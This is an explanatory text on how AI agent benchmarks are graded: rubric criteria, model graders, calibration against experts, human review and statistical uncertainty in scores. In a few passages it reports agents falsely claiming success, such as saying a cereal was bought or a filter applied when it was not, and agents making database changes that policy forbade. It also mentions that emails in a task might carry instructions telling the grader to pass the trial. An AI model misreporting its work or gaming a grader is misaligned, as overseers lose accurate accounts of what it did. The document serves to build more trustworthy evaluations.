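FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is meant to build the maintainers' judgement into the grader. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the first version's 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as *blockers*, meaning that they would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

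Several of the checks go beyond an ordinary test suite:

- The harness runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, since a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault.
- A scope check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, and the harness then runs them as usual.

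The last of these would give credit to an agent that solved the Pylint task without naming its function `get_annotation`. But a model that can rewrite a test to fit the agent's work might also make the test accept a difference that matters.

Each task's author tests the criteria by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a wrong solution past the grader. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same article the 81% refers to all misclassifications and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". The tasks are private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily tell which claim is correct. Epoch AI labels the next version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

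Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, with tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted, often because reviewers found an error in the original. One automated audit found a security hole in a project's published code. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Since a mergeable patch can still lose marks for minor faults, at least 45.5% of its patches must have cleared every blocker.

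The new version emphasises thoroughness. If the instruction mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that specifies nearly everything, including that the new program must run at least 5,000 times faster than the old one.

Thoroughness criteria are hard to reconcile with the advice that an instruction should state everything the grader checks. OpenAI would call a test "too wide" if it checked for something the description didn't mention, and a thoroughness criterion does that on purpose. The difference is supposed to be that a competent programmer could work out the thoroughness requirement from the instruction and the existing code. Nobody could have worked out the other two SymPy problems from the description of the third without at least looking for them,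 whereas a programmer can find a second copy of the same bug in the existing code. In practice the distinction isn't always clear, and the way to check is to have other experts attempt the task without seeing the criteria. Cognition's researchers did this for a random subset of the first version's tasks.

One of the first version's tasks shows how strict a maintainer's standard can be. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends its text. A grader that checked only behaviour would have passed the patch. The stricter verdict is more useful to a team that will maintain the code for years, though someone who needs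 a script for one afternoon could reasonably accept the patch.

### Checking the outcome or the path

All the checks so far examine what the agent left behind. A harness can also check the steps the agent took, which are recorded in the transcript. In an illustrative evaluation from Anthropic, an agent repairs a login fault, and one grader requires it to call a tool for reading files in the login folder, then an editing tool, then one that runs the tests. An agent that displayed a file from that folder with an ordinary command instead would fail that grader, even if its repair was perfect.

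Stronger agents are likely to find more such routes. A path check also does little to prevent false passes, since an agent can read the right file, edit it, run the tests and still get the repair wrong.

Some steps are part of the task, however. Anthropic's example of a refund evaluation requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and to refund no more than $100. Skipping the identity check, like skipping the confirmation in τ-bench, can leave the same records as careful work, so the grader has to examine the agent's steps to find out that it would also have paid an impostor. The grader also has to examine the steps to catch forbidden actions, such as copying customers' details to an outside website, which may leave no trace in the database that it compares.

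A workable rule is to check a step only if a competent person would be wrong to skip it, and to let the agent choose the rest of its route. Sometimes the task's author can make the step part of the outcome. If the identity tool writes an entry to the database each time it runs, the comparison at the end of the trial will catch an agent that never called it. Order can matter too. Verifying the customer after paying the refund is no use, so the entry needs a step number that the grader can compare with the refund's.

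Programmed path checks can verify which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order. They can't measure whether the agent explained the refund clearly or replied civilly to an angry customer. For those parts of the refund task, Anthropic's example uses a language model as the grader.

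## Grading by language models and by people

Reports, presentations and designs, like the refund conversation, have qualities that a program can't check. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, lists several, including whether a report suits its audience and whether a presentation looks coherent. A script can count the sources in a report, but it would pass a report with twenty irrelevant ones.

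Most tasks that need a model or a person to grade them also have parts that a program can check. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) graded three research agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Programs made about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task, and an expert rubric was used to score analytical rigour, relevance and three other qualities from 0 to 3. Anthropic recommends using programmed graders where possible, model graders where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to validate the other graders.

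### How a model grader works

A model grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge", checks an agent's work against a rubric, or list of criteria. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) uses one to test an agent that works with email and files. In one task, the user wants the agent to find past emails with a colleague, work out which of the linked documents are current, and prepare a reply. Across the benchmark, 349 Python rules check definite facts, and a model, GPT-5.6-Luna, applies another 672 criteria, such as whether the agent ignored outdated files.

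The grader receives the rubric, the task, the starting files, the transcript, the final state and a log of every change. From the reply alone, it couldn't determine which files the agent had opened. The evaluators withhold the reference transcripts, perhaps because a grader shown one good approach might mark down others. They also tell the grader to treat everything in the task as untrusted data, since an email could contain an instruction to pass the trial.

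However, a reference *answer* can help. *RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a model grader agreed with human raters on which of two texts was better. On complete writing tasks, agreement fell from 92% to 72% without the rubric, and further still without a good reference text.

Anthropic suggests a separate call to the grading model for each dimension of quality, so that a good impression on one doesn't raise the others. A long rubric would then require many calls. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, has a median of 43 criteria per task, which would mean 43 calls per trial. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) replaced one call per criterion with one for the whole checklist on a finance benchmark.

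Some items on that checklist describe errors, and a report earns the mark if the grader finds no such error. An empty report would therefore earn all of those marks, much as τ-bench's do-nothing agent passed tasks that called for a refusal.

Anthropic also recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Unless a person grades those trials, the evaluator has to either count them as failures or exclude them, as with crashed trials.

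Finally, the harness combines the verdicts. *RubricSearch* (2026), which trains search agents, calculates two scores:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k, \qquad v = \prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The sum $s$ gives partial credit, while the product $v$ is 1 only if the work meets every criterion. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

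When a report must meet every criterion to pass, the grader's mistakes also add up. Suppose a report is perfect and the grader wrongly fails each of the 43 criteria 2% of the time, independently. The report then passes with probability $0.98^{43} \approx 42\%$. If the criteria instead earned equal partial credit, its score would average 98%.

### Classifying and writing the criteria

Steunebrink classifies rubric criteria on four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. The table applies them to one criterion for the email task, "the reply relies on the current file". The details are invented for illustration.

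| Axis | What it describes | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation surface | What the grader examines | The reply and the files the agent opened | The reply alone |
| Verification mechanism | How the grader checks | A model compares the reply with the file | A program searches the reply for the new deadline |
| Scoring semantics | How the verdict affects the score | Failure costs 10% of the marks | Failure sets the whole score to zero |
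| Criterion origin | Where the criterion came from | An expert wrote it | A model drafted it and a person reviewed it |

Steunebrink calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that a choice on one doesn't restrict the choices on the others. For example, if the model grader often misreads the deadline, the evaluator can check it with a program instead, without changing the criterion's weight.

The origin of the criteria affects what they cover. In DuMateBench, a model drafts each rubric from the task and people review it. The developers then freeze the rubric before any agent produces work, so nobody can fit the criteria to a particular answer. FinProBench derives its criteria from documents that finance professionals produced at work. Tasks for the same job share 60–70% of their criteria, which cut the estimated time to build a rubric from four hours to 35 minutes. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026)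 points out that a grader can't apply a criterion missing from its rubric. Checking the grader's verdicts won't reveal the omission, because every verdict may be correct.

A rubric can also be too lenient or too strict. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, went through three versions. The first was a checklist on which scores bunched at the top. The second penalised ordinary omissions too heavily, and the third kept a high standard for full marks but gave partial credit for real analysis. A rubric score therefore partly reflects how strict the rubric is, so 70% on one benchmark can't be compared with 70% on another.

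Many rubrics describe each level of a scale in words, but the descriptions can overlap. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades factual support on a five-point scale, where a 4 means that most claims are traceable to the agent's tool results and a 3 means that the key claims are supported but some notable claims are not. A report in which 70% of claims are traceable, including all the key ones, could get either score.

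Even clear criteria may not determine which work is better. Suppose report A scores 9 for thoroughness and 5 for clarity, and report B scores 6 and 8. If thoroughness has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1-w$, A wins only when $w$ is above one half. A rubric that only lists the two qualities doesn't set $w$, but a model grader will usually pick a winner anyway. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that models without a reasoning step invented rules for such conflicts, such as siding with whichever answer won on more criteria, and that a leading reasoning model didn't state the trade-off it had assumed. Evaluators can avoid this by setting explicit weights. In *Trace2Eval*, experts gave three groups of criteria weights of 50%, 35% and 15%.

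### Calibrating a grader against experts

Evaluators check a model grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same trials. They use some of the labelled trials to improve the rubric and prompt, and keep the rest as a *held-out set* for testing the finished grader. If they tested it on the same trials they used to improve it, they might overestimate its accuracy on new ones, because the wording could be tuned too closely to those trials.

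Suppose experts and a grader both judge 100 held-out trials of a hard task:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Experts fail | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The grader matches the experts' verdicts on 88 trials, but it fails 6 of the 10 successful trials, a false fail rate of 60%. It passes 6 of the 90 unsuccessful trials, a false pass rate of 7%. A grader that failed every trial would match the experts more often, on 90 trials.

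*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sides kept their pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Here both pass 10% of trials, so

$$p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33.$$

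A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader that fails everything gets 0.

The grader in this example also reports the right pass rate, 10%, because its six false passes cancel its six false fails. An evaluator who compared only the totals would think the grader was perfect. But the errors might not cancel with another agent, and a developer who read the ten transcripts it passed for ideas would mostly be reading failures.

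A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the share of trials that succeed. A grader that is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures has a kappa of 0.80 if half the trials succeed and 0.59 if a tenth do. FinProBench accepts a rubric only if different graders using it reach a kappa of at least 0.75, a threshold this grader would meet on the easier set but not on the harder one. It is therefore best to publish the grader's error rates on successes and on failures along with kappa. Evaluators can also use these rates to correct the agent's score for known grader error.

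### How well model graders judge agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trials by web agents built on four models. Six experts labelled whether the agent in each trial succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating itself. Twelve model graders judged the 1,106 trials in the test set.

No model grader had a *precision* above 70%, so at least three in ten of the trials each one passed were failures. The benchmarks' own programmed checks had a precision of 84%, but they recognised only 56% of the successful trials, compared with 83% for the most precise model grader, which used GPT-4o. One check rejected a sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the answer key required the name alone. The programmed checks and the GPT-4o grader both ranked a Qwen agent above a GPT-4o agent on WebArena, although the experts put the GPT-4o agent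 ahead by 42% to 33%.

Side effects were much harder to detect. When a grader based on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced Online-Mind2Web and a grader for it, WebJudge. They ran six agents on 300 tasks, and at least two people labelled each trial, with a third settling disagreements. WebJudge works in three steps:

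1. A model lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the trial succeeded from the requirements, the kept screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time. The published pass rates imply a kappa between 0.65 and 0.74, depending on the agent. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena trials for Lù and colleagues, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.78 if both passed about the same share of trials. WebJudge therefore agreed with human labels nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other, at least on tasks where success is visible on the screen.

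Xue and colleagues then tried WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench trials, where its precision was 82% with o4-mini and 74% with GPT-4o. But the o4-mini version estimated the agents' success rates less accurately, with an average error of 10.5 points compared with 5.9 for GPT-4o. Its precision was higher because it was strict, which also made it reject many real successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports this with 931 expert-labelled trials by phone agents. A grader's accuracy was strongly associated with ranking the agents correctly, but its precision was not. High precision matters more to someone collecting successful transcripts to train a model.

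*StructAgent* (2026) used a WebJudge-style grader with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On 150 held-out trials, the grader agreed with human labels 86% of the time, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails. That is about the same agreement as o4-mini reached a year earlier, although the trials were different and a sample of 150 leaves a margin of error of about 6 points.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that a model grader did much worse on τ²-Bench. Im compared the grader's verdicts with the benchmark's own check of the final database across 2,160 airline and retail trials. The grader gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a trial again, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of trials. In 11 trials, the agent made a database change that the policy forbade. The grader passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it was shown, and giving it the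 policy document didn't help. A stronger model still passed 6. A simple rule that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

Eleven trials are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the benchmark's check can also be wrong. Even so, a company that tested its airline agent only with this grader would have missed nearly every forbidden change. The results may differ from WebJudge's because the tasks differ. A grader can check a restaurant search by looking at the filters on the screen, but to judge a cancellation it has to apply the policy to the customer's ticket.

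### When the agent claims success

Many false passes happen because the grader relies on what the agent wrote. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the task is to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent puts Cocoa Puffs in the basket, reports that it has found the product and stops without buying it. The grader still judges that the agent bought the cereal. In another trial, an agent fails several times to apply a search filter and then writes that it succeeded, and the grader repeats the claim.

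*OmniStepBench* (2026) checked for such errors by having a second model review suspicious positive scores against the transcript and the files. The review found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support. In many of these cases, the first grader had mistaken plausible text for completed work. Because the second model reviewed only positive scores, it couldn't restore credit to trials the first grader had wrongly failed.

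One remedy is to withhold the agent's claims from the grader. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer, partly because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contained invented details. They suspect that agents' reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark, were partly due to a grader that did read the answers. But Im's grader passed nearly all the forbidden changes even without the transcript, so persuasion can't explain every false pass.

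Evaluators can test whether a model grader catches errors by planting some in the transcripts it grades. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a correct transcript and damages it, for example by adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist or changing the values the agent passed to a real one. If the grader prefers the damaged transcript to the original, it has missed an error whose location the evaluator knows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also plants failures, to test graders of research agents. *BabelJudge* also warns that graders may prefer a longer transcript even if the extra steps add nothing.

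### Changing the grading model

The results from Online-Mind2Web show how much depends on the model inside the grader. All the figures below are pass rates in percent for the same trials:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
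| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini as the grader lowered every score by 8 to 14 points. If one team had graded Browser Use with GPT-4o and another had graded SeeAct with o4-mini, Browser Use would have appeared to lead by 10 points, although people rated the two agents almost equal.

Two recent models can disagree just as much. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol graded 1,400 transcripts of AI patent examinations on five criteria, with four or five points counting as a pass. They agreed on 71.7%, passing 978 together and failing 26 together. Whichever grader passed each of the other 396, kappa can't exceed 0.08, so the agreement is at best barely better than chance. The graders noticed the same weakness in the legal reasoning but differed in how severely they penalised it. Comparing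 their scores on each criterion would show this, whereas their final verdicts look almost unrelated.

An evaluator replacing a grading model should run the new one on the held-out set and re-grade the old trials. If the scores shift, the old model's scores shouldn't be compared directly with the new model's. Keeping the raw transcripts and final states makes re-grading possible even after the old model is no longer available.

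#### Preference for the grader's own family

A model grader may also favour agents built on models from the same company. The table is consistent with this. Human graders put Operator ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5 points, but the two OpenAI graders put it ahead by 11 or 12. When o4-mini was the grader, the two Claude agents' scores also fell furthest below those based on human labels.

The trials in AgentRewardBench suggest the opposite. On WebArena, the GPT-4o grader overrated the Qwen agent by 19 points, the Claude agent by 9 and the GPT-4o agent by 8. On another benchmark, WorkArena++, it underrated the GPT-4o agent by 7 points, more than it underrated any other agent. Xue and colleagues argue that family preference should matter less when the grader looks mainly at screenshots, since no model wrote those. They may be right, and Claude's successful trials could also have been harder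 to recognise from the screenshots. The evidence doesn't establish that graders generally favour agents from their own model family, but an evaluator comparing two companies' models has good reason to use graders from both and check each grader against human labels.

Hiding the agent's identity from the grader is an easy precaution. LegalScope's evaluator saw one answer at a time, without the model's name or earlier scores. Removing the name can't hide a model's writing style, though.

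### Human graders

Experts disagree with one another, even though calibration treats their verdicts as correct. Two web-agent researchers disagreed on about one in ten WebArena trials, where success is fairly well defined, and the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. A model grader that agrees with one expert 90% of the time may therefore be doing as well as a second expert would.

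Less qualified graders may miss distinctions that experts notice. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) re-examined a set of text summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated on four criteria. The crowd workers' ratings were nearly interchangeable across the criteria, as if each worker had rated an overall impression, while the experts' ratings differed between criteria. The model graders' ratings resembled the experts' more than the crowd workers'. Calibrating a model grader against crowd workers could therefore make it worse.

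Human grading benefits from some of the same precautions as model grading. Graders need a written rubric and shouldn't know which agent they are judging. At least two should judge each trial independently before discussing it, because discussion can make an ambiguous case look clear. Lù and colleagues' experts discussed disputed trials until they agreed. This gives each trial a single label, but the number of initial disagreements is also worth publishing because it limits how much agreement to expect from a model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which labels individual steps of computer use, measured reliability by comparing each annotator's labels with those a reviewer made before seeing the annotator's.

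Tired reviewers also make errors. Operator's trials often exceeded 100 screenshots, and a person who reads thirty such trials in a day may stop checking the details. Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue, along with differences between reviewers, among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. If all of one agent's trials come last, fatigue affects only that agent's grades, so the order should be random. Repeating a few trials hours later, without telling the reviewer, shows whether their standard has changed.

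The main obstacle to grading by people is the time it takes. Grading the 21,730 trials behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by hand at ten minutes each would take about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and having a second person grade each trial would double that. Most teams can pay experts to label only a few hundred trials, so the choice of trials matters. Estimating a model grader's error rate requires a random sample. Labeling extra trials on which two model graders disagree can help improve the rubric, but adding them to the random sample would overstate the grader's error rate.

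In some fields, experts can disagree without either being wrong. Anthropic notes that experts may differ on whether a research report is comprehensive, and that a market scan and a scientific report need different standards. Two consultants might reasonably disagree about whether a client should enter a new market, and a majority vote would wrongly treat one answer as the only correct one. The evaluator can instead grade what both would accept, such as correct figures and a fair account of the risks, and report the remaining ratings separately. For example, reporting that seven of ten experts would use a report is more informative than recording a "pass".

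### Scale and shared blind spots

The case for model graders is mainly practical. They can read every trial, apply dozens of criteria and re-grade an old set overnight. Without them, many evaluations of reports and conversations would be too small to compare agents, or evaluators would measure qualities that a program can count instead of the important ones. Model graders also accept correct answers that rigid checks reject.

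A language model used as a grader may have the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. If both models learned an outdated tax rule, the agent will put it in its report and the grader will approve it. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes is likely to be ones that a similar model can't detect.

Repeating a judgement reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors. *RAR^2* (2026) has a model judge each criterion three times and averages the verdicts. Averaging would have done little for Im's grader, which hardly varied and was consistently wrong about the forbidden changes. A panel of different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err on 20% of trials, their majority verdict is wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they all err on the same trials.

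A grader doesn't have to know more than the agent if it has better information. The evaluator can give it the current tax rule, an expert's reference report, the final database and a list of what changed. Checking a report against that material is easier than writing the report. Blind spots that the grader shares with the agent are most serious when the grader has only the agent's account and its own general knowledge. This is often the case in live services, where no answer key exists.

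Model grading is reasonable for qualities such as clarity and relevance when experts have written the rubric and a held-out set shows how often the grader errs. A program should instead check facts that the environment records, such as whether a refund was paid or a booking was changed against the policy, and the model's grade shouldn't be able to override the result.

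## Turning repeated runs into a score

Once the graders have judged every trial, the harness combines hundreds of passes and failures into a score. Most harnesses report the share of trials that passed. This share is an estimate, but many published results don't report its uncertainty.

### One success or all of them

If an agent passes a task with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chances of at least one success in *k* trials (pass@k) and of *k* successes in a row (pass^k) are

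$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% but a pass^3 of only $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

A high pass@k helps only someone who can tell which attempt worked. A programmer with a good test suite can run three patches and keep one that passes. A client who receives three different tax reports may be unable to tell which is correct, so an agent with a pass@3 of 98% could still be of little use to them.

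Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. If a harness runs $n$ trials of a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If $c$ of $n$ trials succeed, $\binom{c}{k}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ trials contain only successes. Suppose an agent passes 7 of 10 trials. Of the 120 possible sets of three trials, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimated pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and the estimated pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

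Cubing the observed 70% gives 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For example, if an agent's true success rate is 50% and the harness runs two trials, squaring the observed rate gives 100%, 25%, 25% and 0% in the four equally likely cases. The average is 37.5%, although the true pass^2 is 25%. The formula gives 100% when both trials succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages 25%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yao and colleagues later gave the matching estimate for pass^k.

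The harness calculates these estimates for each task and then averages them. It can't calculate them from the agent's overall pass rate, because two agents that both average 75% can have different scores. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass^3 of 42%, while one that always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^3 of 75%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that one coding agent, tested ten times on SWE-bench Verified, averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, the same average would have produced a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, so the agent must have passed some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A whole benchmark usually includes tasks that the agent always fails, which keep pass@k below 100%, and tasks that it always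 passes, which keep pass^k above 0%. Anthropic's statement that by ten trials pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% is therefore roughly right for a single task with a middling success rate, but not for most benchmarks.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of trials that passed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, their measure of outcome consistency is

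$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Consistency was low for all 15 models. An overall reliability score, which also covers how well agents cope with disruptions and predict their own failures, improved only slightly over two years of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA.

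Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their behaviour vary more. The formula may also contribute, since it gives consistent failure a high score. An agent that passes each task 10% of the time would score about 0.64, and one that passes each task 60% of the time would score about 0.04, although most users would prefer the second. With only five trials, the measure also overstates consistency, because five results can't split evenly between passes and failures. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

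Repeating the same instruction probably understates how much results will vary for users. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, many models' accuracy fell noticeably. The same models handled simulated tool failures well. A company whose customers phrase one request in many ways should vary the wording between trials.

### The uncertainty in an average

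A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its authors could have written. Another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score, and so would another set of trials on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources. If there are $n$ tasks with $K$ trials each, the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

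$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{trial}}/K}{n}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of the success rate across tasks, and $V_{\text{trial}}$ is the variance between trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. For pass-or-fail grades, the two add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's average success rate.

Suppose an agent averages 60% on pass/fail tasks. The total variance is then $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Suppose also that 0.14 of this comes from differences between tasks and 0.10 from differences between trials of the same task.

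| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 250 | 1 | 3.1 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a single pass through 50 tasks can't distinguish a true rate of 47% from one of 73%. Running each task five times helps only a little, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Spreading the same 250 trials over 250 different tasks would cut the error of the single pass by more than half.

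When 50 tasks are run five times each, a common mistake is to treat the results as 250 independent observations. That gives a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 5.7. The correct method is to average each task's trials, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Errors of this size are apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

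Repeated trials help more when a team cares only about the tasks it already has. An airline with a regression suite of 50 essential requests doesn't need its score to generalise to other requests, so $V_{\text{task}}$ drops out. One trial per task then gives a standard error of 4.5 points, and five trials reduce it to 2.0.

Benchmark results are usually used to support a broader claim, about coding or customer service in general, so the uncertainty should include the variation from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. For the coding agent that averaged 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points when the choice of tasks is also included.

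Publishing the best of several runs also biases the score. The same agent's best run scored 37.0%. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 between runs, although the harness reset the software to the same state each time. On an expense-claim task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model couldn't do so reliably.

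Some evaluators set the model's temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs. Miller advises against this because it changes the agent under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. The setting doesn't eliminate the variation either. Even if it did fix each task's result, it could turn differences between trials into differences between tasks, which repeated runs can't average out. For example, a model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time might always get it right, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time might always get it wrong.

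### Tasks that pass or fail together

The formula for the standard error assumes that tasks are independent. But many benchmarks draw tasks in groups, such as several bugs from one software project or several questions about one document. If an agent can't install a project's software, it may fail every task from that project, and the evaluator learns little more from ten such failures than from one.

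*Clustered* standard errors correct for this by accounting for how closely results within a group agree. For groups of equal size $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 50 tasks come in ten groups of five with a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles and the standard error rises from 6.9 to 9.8 points.

Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A similar correction could matter for SWE-bench, whose tasks all come from 12 projects, although estimates from only 12 groups are rough. When each task in a group is run several times, the evaluator should cluster by group, which also accounts for the repeated trials.

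### Comparing two agents

An evaluator who runs two agents on the same tasks can compare them task by task. This *paired* comparison is more precise than comparing two averages because both agents face the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks once:

| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A passes | 24 | 8 |
| Agent A fails | 4 | 14 |

Agent A leads by 64% to 56%. The agents got the same result on 38 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other 12, of which A alone passed 8 and B alone passed 4. The standard error of the 8-point gap is 6.8 points, compared with 9.8 if the evaluator ignored the pairing. The 95% interval runs from about –5 to +21 points, so the result doesn't establish that A is better.

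Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one trial per task, the variance of the difference is roughly $p(1-p)$, the same as the variance of one model's score. This held on SWE-bench Verified. A reader can therefore estimate the uncertainty in a paired gap from just the score and the number of tasks.

Miller's formula then gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$:

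$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference on one task. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For two agents near 60% with a true gap of 5 points, the requirements are roughly as follows, if the variance between trials is 0.10 for each agent and Wang's rule holds:

| Design | Variance of the difference | Tasks needed |
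|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent, one trial each | 0.48 | 1,500 |
| Same tasks, one trial each | 0.24 | 750 |
| Same tasks, five trials each | 0.08 | 250 |

Repeated trials help much more in a paired comparison than they did with a single score, because pairing has already removed most of the variation between tasks and most of what remains comes from the trials. The last design needs more trials in total, about 2,500 compared with 1,500. It suits a benchmark whose tasks take a lot of work to write, while a team with plenty of tasks does better running more of them once each.

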